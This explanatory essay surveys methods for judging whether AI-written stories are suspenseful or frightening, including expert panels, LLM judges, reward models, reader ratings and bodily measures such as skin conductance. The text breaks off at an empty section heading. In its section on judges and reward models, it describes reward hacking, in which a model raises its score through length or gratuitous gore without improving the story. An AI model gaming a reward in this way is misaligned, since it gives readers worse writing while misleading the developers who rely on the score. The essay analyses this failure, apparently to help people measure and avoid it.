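# How to Measure Whether AI-Written Stories Are Suspenseful or Frightening

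## What it means to measure whether a story is frightening or suspenseful

Measuring suspense or fear in a story means putting a number or rank on its effect on readers. By the early 1980s, psychologists were stopping readers at fixed points in a short story and asking how much suspense or surprise they felt. Developers of large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, now need similar measurements to tell whether a model asked for a scary story has written one. If they then train the model on the resulting scores, it will produce more of whatever raises them.

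A few invented sentences are enough to show the trouble. A woman is alone in her house in the evening. Here is a plain version:

> Joan was washing up when a stair creaked. She turned off the tap and listened, but heard nothing. She dried her hands, switched off the kitchen light and went up to bed.

A bloody version:

> Joan was washing up when a stair creaked. She screamed. A man burst in with a knife, blood all down his shirt, and she screamed again, sick with terror, as he slashed her arm to the bone. Then the window exploded and a second man came through it, howling.

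And a forewarned version:

> At four that afternoon, while Joan was at the shops, a man had let himself in at the back door and sat down on the attic stairs. Joan was washing up when a stair creaked. She turned off the tap and listened, but heard nothing. She dried her hands, switched off the kitchen light and went up to bed.

The forewarned version adds one sentence to the beginning of the plain version. Joan does and feels the same things in both. The man may be on the attic stairs in the plain version too, but the narrator doesn't mention him.

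People asked which version is scarier will judge by different criteria. Anyone counting threats will pick the bloody version, and so will anyone who goes by how frightened Joan is, since she isn't frightened at all in the forewarned version. Readers who go by their own unease might well pick the forewarned version, though some will find it too quiet to bother them. Others will pick the bloody version because the arm disgusts them, without asking whether disgust is the same as fear.

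The bloody version also shows what cheap escalation looks like, which is raising a score for fear or suspense by adding threat, gore, volume or emotive words without improving the reader's experience. In the 1981 book *Danse Macabre*, Stephen King ranked the gross-out last among his own methods, after terror and horror. *Why "Danse Macabre" Remains Essential Reading For Any Horror Buff*, by Curran, quotes him: "if I find that I cannot horrify, I'll go for the gross-out." King did not say that the gross-out fails, and if the knife does frighten a reader more, that reader has got what they came for. So nobody can identify cheap escalation from the text alone. It takes separate measurements of the score and the reader's experience, to show that the score rose without the experience improving.

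### Suspense, surprise and the other emotions

Suspense is a reader's tense anticipation of an outcome that matters. Surprise is the reaction to an event the reader did not expect. The film director Alfred Hitchcock gave the classic illustration of the difference in an interview with François Truffaut. Two people are chatting at a table with a bomb under it. If viewers don't know about the bomb, they sit through a dull conversation and get fifteen seconds of surprise when it goes off. If they have watched an anarchist plant the bomb and can see from a clock that it will go off in fifteen minutes, the same conversation gives them fifteen minutes of suspense.

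*Hitchcock, Lessing, and the bomb under the table* (Bordwell, 2013) traces the idea to the German dramatist Gotthold Lessing, who argued in the 1760s that keeping a secret from the audience produces only a short surprise, while telling them in advance keeps them uneasy for much longer. Hitchcock made an exception for stories in which the twist is the whole point.

Psychologists made this craft lore testable. In *Stories Are to Entertain*, Brewer and Lichtenstein (1982) separated the events of a story from the order in which the narrator reveals them, and showed how the same events can produce suspense, surprise or curiosity. In their example, a sniper is outside a house, a man named Charles walks to the window, and the sniper shoots him. If the narrator mentions the sniper at the start, the reader feels suspense. If the narrator leaves the sniper out and gives no hint of the omission, the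 shot is a surprise. If the narrator begins with Charles falling dead, the reader knows that something is missing and is curious to find out what, as is usual in a detective story. Joan's scene works the same way. If the writer moved the sentence about the man to the end, the reader would be surprised. If the writer cut that sentence but let Joan notice that the back door is open, the reader would be curious.

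An earlier experiment by the same two psychologists used a story with almost the same bomb as Hitchcock's, but in a car. *Brewer & Lichtenstein (1981)* (2007), a web summary, describes the story, in which a district attorney named Sam Levine drives home without knowing that a bomb in his car is on a ten-minute timer. Readers who learned of the bomb on the first page gave the story an average liking score of 4.85. Readers who learned of it only after the explosion gave it 4.30, and readers of a version with no bomb gave it 2.15. The comparison with the bombless version proves little about storytelling, because that version removes the danger along with the suspense. Comparing the first two versions is more informative because only the reader's knowledge differs, and the gap between their scores is fairly small. Readers liked the surprise version too, which is a good reason not to treat a liking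 score as a suspense score.

Fear, as used here, is the feeling a reader has in response to a threat in a story. *Toward a general psychological model of tension and suspense* (Lehne and Koelsch, 2015) uses "fear" only for bad outcomes that a person can specify and "anxiety" for vaguer ones. In that usage, an unexplained creak produces anxiety, and a man on the attic stairs produces fear. Suspense overlaps with fear but is broader, because a reader can also be in suspense about whether something good will happen.

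Dread is harder to define. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* (Martin, 2019), a review of research on horror films, describes it as what replaces suspense once the viewer is completely certain what will happen. Bordwell would still call that a kind of suspense, but different from the kind in Hitchcock's example of a bomb under a table. The audience of a Greek tragedy knows that catastrophe is coming, while the people at the table might still escape. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters to anyone who hopes to calculate suspense from uncertainty. The safest use of "dread" is for apprehension about an outcome that the reader regards as settled.

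Startle and disgust are also often confused with fear. Startle is a reflex to a sudden event. Laboratories produce it with a 50-millisecond, 95-decibel burst of white noise and measure how hard the person blinks. Martin identifies it as the mechanism that horror films use when a loud bang follows a long silence. Written stories have no soundtrack, so findings about jump scares apply poorly to them. Disgust is revulsion at the cut arm, while fear is a response to the man holding the knife. One definition that Martin cites treats horror as a compound of terror and revulsion, so people asked to rate "horror" may be reporting either.

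Researchers have long measured at least some of these reactions separately. In *Story Structure and Reader Affect in American and Hungarian Short Stories*, readers stopped after each fifth of a story and rated suspense, surprise, irony, curiosity about the past and curiosity about the future on separate seven-point scales. A single scale marked "scary" can't distinguish between these reactions.

### Four things a score may describe

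Even with the emotion settled, a score still has to belong to somebody or something. It may describe:

- the words on the page
- the emotion a character shows
- the emotion the author intended
- the emotion a reader feels

Joan's scene shows how these can differ. A program that counts words such as "blood" and "scream" would score the forewarned version zero, because it contains no emotive words. A score for Joan's emotions would be just as low, yet its author plainly meant to unsettle readers. Brewer and Lichtenstein made the same point about Charles, who strolls to the window without a care. They argued that the reader's feeling is what matters, and that the character may have no idea of the danger.

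Software for detecting emotion in text has mostly measured the emotions expressed in the text rather than those the reader feels. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) reports that most datasets with emotion labels try to capture what the author expressed. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) adds that assigning one emotion to a whole text, without specifying who feels it, oversimplifies what the text conveys. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf fear detector may therefore have a good tool for finding frightened characters and fearful wording, but no evidence that it can detect whether a story frightens readers.

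Readers' ratings can still be ambiguous. Lehne and Koelsch note that a person can recognise that a film scene is meant to be suspenseful without feeling any suspense, and they advise researchers to tell participants which of the two to rate. Readers may answer "How suspenseful is this passage?" by judging the author's intention, whereas "How tense do you feel right now?" is about their own state. Many studies use wording closer to one or the other without mentioning the difference, so it is worth checking the wording before comparing their numbers.

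### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it comes out much the same when somebody repeats it, whether that is the same rater next week or a different rater today. Percentages of agreement are a poor guide to this, because raters will agree fairly often by luck. An agreement coefficient corrects for luck. The best known for this kind of work is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

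α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement that the raters actually showed and D_e is the disagreement one would expect if chance had produced their ratings. Perfect agreement gives 1. Agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Krippendorff's simplest example has two observers, Meg and Owen, who each mark ten items 0 or 1. Suppose the items are passages and 1 means "frightening". They match on six of the ten, which is barely better than chance. Fourteen of their twenty marks are zeros, and two people handing out that mix of marks at random would disagree on about 44.2 percent of the passages. Meg and Owen disagree on 40 percent. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095, so their marks give almost no reliable information about which passages are frightening. For ratings on a scale, alpha can also count a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7.

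A fear score needs construct validity as well as high agreement. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. Two people counting how often the word "blood" occurs will agree perfectly, giving an alpha of 1, but their count would not measure fear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard checks with mathematics tests. A model that does well on one mathematics test should do well on another (convergent validity). Mathematics scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with history trivia scores, or there would be no grounds for saying that the tests measure mathematics in particular (discriminant validity). Similarly, a fear score should rise when readers report more fear, but not merely because a story is longer or gorier.

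Developers often skip this step. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. About 78 percent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. These benchmarks cover abilities such as reasoning and coding, and there is no obvious reason to expect tests of "scariness" to be better defined or validated.

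*LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that predictions can correlate with readers' ratings even when they ignore the story being rated. The researchers divided 39 Chinese-language literary excerpts into seven segments each, and 81 adults rated, among other things, how calm or activated they felt after every segment. Psychologists call this arousal. It is not the same as fear or suspense, but both usually involve it. The researchers then predicted each excerpt's arousal curve by averaging the curves of the other 38, without using the excerpt itself. These predictions correlated with the readers' average at 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical shape and 0 no relation. One of the language models they tested, GPT-5.6-sol, reached 0.61, but a model could get much of that score just by assuming that stories build up towards the end. The study did find evidence that models follow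 the particular text as well, though it was weaker for arousal than for how pleasant or unpleasant a passage felt. A typical reader's arousal curve correlated with the average of the other readers at only 0.27.

### Judges, rubrics and reward models

Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers often use a program to score stories. One such program is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. It needs no special training for the task, so it is cheap to set up, but developers can easily trust it too soon.

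A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or an LLM judge uses to score a text. The rubric in *POLARIS* (2026), a project that trains small models to write long stories, includes mechanical correctness and whether the story fulfils the prompt. An LLM judge scores stories against it, and the score becomes part of the training reward.

A reward model learns from people's preferences, and its scores are used to train another model. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, evaluators pick the output they prefer from each pair, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. *POLARIS* objects that this collapses writing quality into a single number. That number would not show whether evaluators preferred the forewarned version for its suspense or for its cleaner sentences.

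Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such scores to train a language model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model produce answers and adjust it towards those that the reward model rates highly.

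Reward hacking means raising a reward score without improving what it was meant to measure, and sometimes while making it worse. Length is the standard example. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an experiment in which rewarding a model for length alone worked about as well as using a learned reward model, which suggests the reward model had learned little beyond length. For fiction, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults such as stories of more than 2,500 words with one epilogue after another, and endings that keep restating the theme in sentimental paragraphs. If the reward were a fear score, the obvious hack would be gratuitous escalation.

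### Four views and five questions

People who study or build these systems hold four broad views on what to measure. Some ask experienced writers or critics to judge the story's craft. Others hold that fear and suspense exist only in readers, so the proper evidence is readers' reports and reactions. A more theoretical group looks at how the story handles uncertainty, using formal models to calculate suspense from what the reader knows and what could still happen. Developers who need thousands of scores a day tend to rely on LLM judges and learned reward models, which they believe can stand in for human opinion.

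The four views part company over five questions:

- Does adding threat make a story more suspenseful or more enjoyable?
- When two readers disagree about how frightening a story is, has one of them made an error, or is the disagreement itself a finding?
- Do automatic judges detect tension, or only its surface signs, such as urgent wording and named emotions, which often accompany tension but do not create it?
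- What happens to the writing when a developer trains a model to raise an emotional score?
- Should a model try to frighten its reader as much as it can, or only as much as the reader asked for?

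## The case for expert judges and creativity tests

People who trust expert judges point out that magazine editors choose stories, and prize juries rank them, without a formula for what makes a story good. On this view, quality is what informed people recognise when they read carefully and judge independently, and no checklist can replace that. A developer who wants to know whether a model has written a good ghost story should therefore ask several people who know ghost stories well to judge it without discussing it with each other.

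### How consensual assessment works

The psychologist Teresa Amabile began turning this idea into a procedure in the late 1970s. Most creativity tests at the time measured creativity as a personality trait, using tasks such as finishing a drawing or listing unusual uses for a brick. In *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, Baer and McKool (2014) argue that the most popular tests of this kind have little validity. They favour Amabile's consensual assessment technique, in which experts rate things people have made, such as stories, poems and collages.

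The usual definition of creativity has two parts, novelty and value. A ghost story in the form of a shopping list is novel, but to have value it must also work as a ghost story. Because this definition doesn't include a way to score creativity, Amabile added a working definition for experiments, in which a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree it is.

Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, set out the steps. For twenty ghost stories they would run roughly like this:

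1. The researcher recruits judges who know this kind of writing well enough to have formed their own standards. They needn't be celebrated authors, but they should know at least as much about it as the people who wrote the stories.
2. The judges work alone. The researcher gives them no training and no definition of creativity.
3. Each judge reads the stories in a different random order.
4. The judges rate the stories against one another, not against the best ghost stories ever written.
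5. They also rate technical skill and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check that "creative" isn't just standing in for "well made" or "I liked it".
6. If the judges agree well enough, usually a reliability of 0.70 or more, the researcher averages their ratings.

The method deliberately gives judges no definition of creativity, because if a researcher trains them to apply her own, their agreement may only show that the training worked.

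The 0.70 threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. Amabile originally calculated reliability as

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Ten judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.2 reach 0.71, which passes. Two such judges reach 0.33. The figure describes how stable the panel's average is, so a reader shouldn't set it beside Krippendorff's alpha, which describes how closely individual raters match. A panel can produce a dependable average while its members disagree a good deal about any one story.

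Relative rating also makes scores harder to compare across batches. A story that scores 5 in a weak batch might score 3 in a strong one, so a developer can't simply compare this month's average with last month's. Including the same few stories in every batch provides a shared reference point for comparing the ratings.

### A creativity test for stories

A writer can't learn what to fix from a single creativity rating. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more detailed instrument, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Its four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) come from an older psychological test of creative thinking. Eight writers and writing teachers proposed 126 measures under those headings, and the researchers merged them into 14 yes/no questions. A story's score is the number of questions it passes.

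The writing test uses the older test's headings but gives them different meanings. In the older test, fluency is the number of meaningful ideas a person produces, but in the writing test it covers pacing, coherence, endings, figurative language and the balance between scene and summary. Flexibility includes convincing points of view and surprising turns, originality covers theme, clichés and form, and elaboration covers setting, character and subtext.

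To try the test, Chakrabarty and colleagues took 12 *New Yorker* stories, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, and summarized each plot in one sentence. Three language models from 2023 then each wrote a story of similar length from every summary. Ten new experts, including professors of creative writing, literary agents and writers with a master's degree in the subject, read the stories in shuffled groups of four without the authors' names. Three experts judged each story and gave a reason for each answer.

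The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests on average. Claude 1.3 passed 30.0 percent, GPT-4 27.9 percent and GPT-3.5 8.7 percent. The five questions below are the closest to what a suspense writer would care about. The agreement figures are Fleiss's kappa, which is on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Question about the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement |
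|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pacing appropriate and balanced? | 8.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 94.4% | 0.39 |
| Are its turns both surprising and appropriate? | 11.1% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 88.9% | 0.39 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 16.7% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 94.4% | 0.33 |
| Is there meaning below the surface? | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% | 0.66 |

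The experts agreed moderately on single questions (0.41 on average) and better on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69), so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using the total. Some of that agreement probably comes from the choice of stories. Experts who can all tell Murakami from GPT-3.5 might still disagree about which of two competent ghost stories is better, and a developer comparing versions of one model needs that harder judgment. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists the highly literary human stories among the dataset's limitations because they may exaggerate the gap between people and machines.

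The experts' written reasons may be more useful than the totals because a developer can act on them. The experts complained of overly moralistic endings, abrupt jumps in time and metaphors that obscured what they were meant to clarify.

The pass rates are now out of date. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges compared excerpts by trained writers with excerpts by newer models imitating well-known authors. The experts preferred the human writing 82.7 percent of the time when the models worked from a prompt alone. That figure fell to about 38 percent after researchers fine-tuned the models by training them further on the imitated author's books, possibly because fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts had been using to spot machine prose.

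Agreement between experts has changed less and is still moderate. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing agreed on quality at a kappa of 0.41, while general readers hardly agreed at all. Researchers also still use the 14 questions. For *NarrativeLoom* (2026), four experts applied them to 40 anonymised stories and then picked the better story in each pair. Adding this comparison is sensible because readers can prefer the story that passes fewer tests.

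### Psychological depth

None of the 14 questions is about whether the story moved the reader. Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to fill that gap in *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*. They drew on reader-response criticism, which treats a story's effect on the reader as part of its meaning, and on text world theory, which describes how readers build a mental model of a story's world. They extracted 143 possible criteria from 95 articles and books, grouped those with common themes, and ended up with five components: authenticity, emotion provocation, empathy, engagement and narrative complexity.

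Five undergraduates from English and psychology departments then rated 97 stories, each about 450 words long, from 1 to 5 on each component. The researchers had picked the students from 47 applicants as informed lay readers, deliberately loosening the expert method. Some of the stories came from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories to a prompt and other users vote on them. GPT-4 and four smaller models wrote the rest from the same prompts.

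The raters agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.72 overall and 0.71 for emotion provocation. GPT-4's stories scored higher than even the most popular Reddit stories on empathy (3.68 against 2.95) and narrative complexity (3.80 against 2.95). The popular Reddit stories scored slightly higher on emotion provocation (3.65 against 3.53), but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

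It is less clear what the emotion score measures. On the rating form, the students marked how far the story provoked "emotion of any kind" in the reader, from "unmoving" to "highly emotional", so a sad story about a dog can score as high as a frightening one. In the tutorial beforehand, however, the questions under the same heading were about the text: how well it depicts emotional experiences and whether it explores the nuances of the characters' feelings. A student who remembered the tutorial might give the forewarned version of Joan's evening a 1, because Joan shows no emotion, while one who went by the form might give it a 4. The high alpha shows that the five students interpreted the scale similarly, but not which interpretation they used.

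GPT-4 looks very poor in one of these studies and fairly accomplished in the other. Harel-Canada and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their shorter stories, which were about a third as long, and richer prompts. They also suspect that Chakrabarty and colleagues hurt the machine stories by making the models expand them repeatedly to reach the right word count. The human writing used for comparison surely matters as well. GPT-4 can write better than a popular Reddit post and worse than Annie Ernaux, so the two results are compatible, but neither measures how good it was in absolute terms.

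### Combining quality, novelty and diversity

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityPrism*, treat creativity as too varied for one test. They combined eight existing tasks, from listing uses for a bottle to writing stories and solving mathematics problems, and sorted 17 measures into quality, novelty and diversity. Quality is whether the output does its job, novelty is how far it departs from what already exists, and diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. Diversity is easy to overlook when judging single stories, because a model could write one excellent scene about a creaking stair and repeat it for every user.

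Across 17 models, a good score under one heading often did not predict a good score under another. Novelty was the least consistent, and some of its measures were negatively correlated. For example, models' scores for surprise in short stories correlated at −0.25 with their scores for finding unusual solutions to coding problems. "Surprise" here means a jump in meaning between neighbouring sentences. A writer can produce that by changing the subject, so it shouldn't be used as a measure of a reader's surprise at an event.

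To automate the scoring, Hou and colleagues kept only the Torrance writing questions on which expert agreement was at least 0.40 and an LLM judge could match the experts. Five of the 14 questions met both conditions: those on the ending and point of view, and the three on originality. Pacing and surprising turns, two of the questions most relevant to suspense, were dropped because expert agreement on each was 0.39. Experts agreed on the subtext question as well as on any other, but it was dropped because the LLM judge could not match them. The combined score therefore leaves out much of the original panel's judgment of suspense. Hou and colleagues advise using only the measures closest to one's own purpose, but none of the 17 is a measure of fear.

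### Slow readers and quick votes

Professional judges are expensive, and a crowd is a cheaper human alternative. On the website LMArena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Surge AI argues that these voters often spend only seconds on a pair, and so reward polish and a strong first impression over coherence and restraint. It says casual voters miss errors such as one in a story where a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there.

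Surge AI's own platform supplied the judges for its rival ranking, Hemingway-bench, and the company stands to gain if developers decide they need careful human readers. Professional screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons for the ranking. They scored each answer overall and on eight narrower qualities, including coherence, creativity, verbosity and humour, but not fear or suspense. The company supports its case against crowds with examples rather than a test in which quick and slow readers judge the same pairs, so it is unknown how much their judgments differ.

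The argument is still a good one for suspense. A voter who skims past the opening sentence of Joan's forewarned version won't know about the man on the attic stairs, and so won't feel the suspense. In a longer story, the crucial fact may be several pages back. But a professional who reads slowly and stops to grade verbosity and coherence reads differently from someone with a ghost story in bed, and the stopping may spoil the effect that the developer wants to measure.

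### Why judges should not know the author

Judges respond to what they know about an author as well as to the text. In one experiment that Hennessey and colleagues describe, students rated collages by children and adults. Students who were told the artists' ages rated the collages as more creative than those who weren't, even when the researcher had swapped the ages.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured the effect of an AI label. They used 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. In all, 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a given style:

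- With no names attached, they chose the AI version 55.3 percent of the time.
- With true labels, they chose it 47.8 percent of the time.
- With the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name, they chose it 61.5 percent of the time.

The gap between true and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for human judges and 34.3 points for AI judges, although the texts were the same. The true labels erased GPT-4's small lead. The human figure mixes two effects, because people saw a celebrated author's name as well as the word "human". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on AI judges. People were also choosing the better imitation of a style, and nobody knows whether a label changes how frightening a story feels by a similar amount.

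Removing the names may not be enough to prevent bias. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* saw no names, yet they attributed the stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to AI more than 80 percent of the time. If they suspected this while answering the 14 questions, bias could explain some of the gap between the AI stories and those from the *New Yorker*. The students who rated psychological depth correctly identified only 27 percent of GPT-4's stories, which may have raised its scores. A careful study would ask judges to guess who wrote each story after they finish rating, then check whether their guesses predict the scores.

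### A creative horror story that frightens nobody

A model might tell the history of a haunted house entirely through estate agents' listings, each quietly correcting the one before. If the form is original, the subtext rich and the ending earned, experts could pass the story on 13 of the 14 questions and admire it without feeling uneasy. The psychological depth ratings include a similar case. One student gave GPT-4's story about an alien who feeds on nightmares 5 for engagement but only 3 for emotion, explaining, "I wasn't really emotional, but it was a good read."

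A creativity test can also miss an improvement in suspense, or reward a change that reduces it. An intruder in the house is a stock situation, so an expert checking Joan's story for clichés might well fail both the plain version and the forewarned one. Moving the sentence about the man to the end might earn the story a pass on surprising turns, but it would remove the suspense that the user asked for.

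Defenders of expert judgement can reasonably reply that developers could ask the experts about fear instead, since consensual assessment isn't limited to creativity. A developer could give horror editors twenty anonymous stories and ask them to rate how frightening each one is compared with the rest, and to rate separately its craft and how much they like it. The ratings of how frightening the stories are would measure fear far better than any creativity total.

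Using expert judges to measure fear rests on an assumption that suits creativity better. Hennessey and colleagues hold that agreement between suitable judges is, by definition, evidence of validity, so a story is highly creative if they independently agree that it is. That is defensible for creativity, which may be nothing more than what informed people recognise. But fear happens in a particular reader, whatever the panel thinks. An editor who has read a thousand ghost stories may recognise a well-placed threat without feeling anything, and may misjudge how it will affect someone who has read ten. The panel's rating is then a prediction about how other people will react, which has to be checked by asking them.

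## The case for measuring the reader's reaction

Some researchers would skip the panel and measure readers' reactions directly, since those are what the panel is trying to predict. On this view, a critic who calls a story tame when its readers are frightened is wrong about its effect, though the critic may be right about the prose. They would have a developer with two versions of Joan's evening give each to a different group of people who like ghost stories and see which group becomes more uneasy.

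### From literary theory to questionnaires

The American critic Louise Rosenblatt argued from the 1930s onwards that a poem or story is an event between a text and a reader. She later distinguished reading for information from reading for the experience. A professional grading a ghost story is probably reading in a way closer to the first.

In the 1970s the German critic Wolfgang Iser argued that texts leave gaps for readers to fill. In the plain version of Joan's evening, the cause of the creak is one of these gaps. One reader imagines an intruder, another imagines old timber, and only the first is uneasy.

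Iser's "implied reader" is a role that a text lays out for its reader, so it can't be surveyed. Researchers in the empirical study of literature, a field that took shape in the 1980s, recruited real readers instead. Even scholars who explain suspense by the structure of a text now depend on them. Onea, Köppe and colleagues (2026), in *The linguistic basis of narrative suspense*, assume that readers can recognise when a text is suspenseful and how suspenseful it is, and test their structural theory against readers' ratings.

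Psychologists have also tried to measure how deeply readers become involved in a story, which they call transportation or absorption. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the best-known questionnaire in 2000. Readers rate on a seven-point scale how easily they could picture themselves in the scene, how much they wanted to learn the ending, and how much they were thinking about activity in the room around them, which lowers the score. The Story World Absorption Scale, from 2014, has items on attention, imagery and feeling for the characters. One item is about whether the reader was surprised at how fast the time had gone.

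Both questionnaires measure absorption rather than fear, and a reader can be just as absorbed in a comedy, so they are more useful alongside a fear rating. Readers who report little fear and little absorption probably never got into the story. If they were deeply absorbed but felt little fear, the model may have written a good story that isn't scary.

### Asking after the story

The easiest method is to ask readers a question or two at the end. *Creating Suspenseful Stories* (2024), which tested an earlier generation of language models, asked 30 people to read generated stories and rate from 1 to 5 how much suspense they felt and how much empathy they had for the protagonist. A noticeable share felt hardly any suspense, and low suspense tended to go with low empathy. These readers may not have cared what happened to the protagonist, though a bored reader might also rate everything low.

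Readers can also compare two versions of a story. In the same project, 57.9 percent of readers found stories with clues to a coming failure more suspenseful, 10.9 percent chose the versions without clues, and the rest called it a tie. The result was much closer (42.1 percent to 36.3) when the stories differed only in whether they explained the failure beforehand or afterwards.

A rating given at the end can't distinguish a story that was tense throughout from a dull one with a shocking last page. It might reflect little besides the last page. In *The underwood project*, McCall, Schofield and colleagues (2022) found some evidence against this second possibility, though they used a virtual world rather than prose. Participants explored a dark underground laboratory on a set of monitors, then rated the creepiness of the whole experience and of short clips of 18 scenes. The overall rating correlated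 most strongly with the rating of a scene in the middle (0.65) and least with those of the first and last scenes (0.25 and 0.23), although the margins of error overlapped.

### Asking during the story

Researchers have to question people during reading to find out where a story frightens them. Repeated answers give a response trajectory, the rise and fall of a reader's suspense from one passage to the next. The interval between answers varies widely. Literary scholars at Stanford rated the suspense they felt in each paragraph from one to ten, according to Stanford News (2016), while Wilmot and Keller (2020) collected judgements for every sentence.

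*Reading a Suspenseful Literary Text Activates Brain Areas Related to Social Cognition* (Lehne, Engel and colleagues, 2015) provides the most thorough example for a single story. The researchers cut E.T.A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", about a student haunted since childhood by a sinister figure, from 12,232 words to 6,859 and divided it into 65 segments of about 105 words. Twenty-three people who didn't know the story read it in a brain scanner at their own pace and rated their suspense on a ten-point scale after each segment. The researchers told them to rate what they felt themselves.

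The correlation between two readers' trajectories averaged only 0.31, but the group's average trajectory has a reliability of about 0.91 by the formula Amabile used for panels of judges. A developer could therefore use the average to find slack passages in a draft, though it would poorly predict how any one reader will feel.

When readers reported more suspense, the scans showed more activity in regions that neuroscientists associate with understanding other people's minds and with predicting events. That fits the idea that a reader in suspense is worrying about what will happen to somebody. The result held after Lehne and colleagues allowed for how eventful each segment was and how emotive its words were, so livelier passages are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But these regions are also active during many other mental tasks, so activity in them doesn't prove that a reader is in suspense.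 The researchers needed the readers' ratings to interpret the scans, so the scans can't replace the ratings.

The researchers also expected more activity in the amygdala, a region often linked to fear, but found no increase. One reason may be that stopping 65 times to press buttons kept readers from becoming absorbed in the story.

*Measuring Suspense in Real Time* (Bentz, Cortez Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory method for recording readers' suspense as a continuous line, which was tried on a German translation of Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Brazilian Cat". For Joan's forewarned version, a rating after the passage would give one number. A continuous line could show whether readers tense up when the man sits down on the attic stairs, when the stair creaks, or only when Joan goes up to bed. But readers have to keep checking how tense they are while following the plot, and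 some people will do that better than others.

### Heart rate and skin conductance

Heart rate and skin conductance, the two most common bodily measurements, don't require readers to describe their feelings. When the nervous system prepares the body for danger, it makes the skin sweat slightly, and damp skin conducts electricity better. A wristband can record slow changes in conductance and the short spikes that follow particular events.

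Ideally, these signals would confirm what people report. Daugherty, Jacksack and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, tested this with 57 students and a virtual-reality skyscraper. Each student rode a virtual lift up about 80 storeys and walked along a virtual plank over the street, with a real, slightly warped one under their feet. Reported anxiety, measured on a scale from 20 to 80, rose from about 34 to 54 among women and from about 29 to 45 among men.

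Heart rate rose as well, but students whose reported fear rose more didn't tend to have larger increases in heart rate (the correlation was −0.04). Only 33 students had usable heart data, so a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.3 would fit the result. Walking may also have raised some students' heart rates whether or not they were afraid.

Students who had said beforehand that they feared heights reported a larger rise in anxiety on the plank, with a correlation of 0.48, but their hearts did not speed up more than other students'. This is some support for self-report, although fear of heights and anxiety were both measured by questionnaire, and a person who tends to give high answers will do so on both.

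A developer comparing two stories relies on group averages, so this mismatch might not matter if the averages agree. Both averages rose on the plank, but they can also disagree. Daugherty and colleagues cite an experiment in which people walked down either a dim path or a well-lit one. The two groups reported similar fear of crime, but heart rate rose 17 percent on the dim path and stayed the same on the lit one.

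In *Contextual and endogenous effects on physiology during a haunted house fear induction*, Tashjian, Fedrigo and colleagues found a better match between skin conductance and reported fear. They put wristbands on 156 paying visitors to a haunted house with 17 rooms. In one room, a truck raced towards the visitors and stopped about 18 inches from the guardrail. In another, staff put bags over the visitors' heads, counted down and shot them with foam balls. Visitors rated from 1 to 10 how frightened they expected to be and, half an hour later, how frightened they had been.

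Visitors who reported more fear had more spikes in skin conductance, but not larger ones. A developer who measured only the size of the spikes would have missed the connection. The comparison is rough because each visitor gave one fear rating for the whole visit, so the researchers couldn't match reported fear to particular rooms.

The two results are compatible because they concern different signals. Skin conductance may be the better measure of fear. In another virtual-reality experiment, *Causal Interactive Links Between Presence and Fear in Virtual Reality Height Exposure*, standing at a height affected skin conductance much more than heart rate (effect sizes of 0.64 and 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1). But skin conductance does not distinguish fear from other kinds of excitement. In the haunted house, its general level was higher among visitors who came with more friends and fewer strangers.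 Tashjian and colleagues suggest that friends may spread fear or make the visit more exciting.

### Why a heart-rate score favours jump scares

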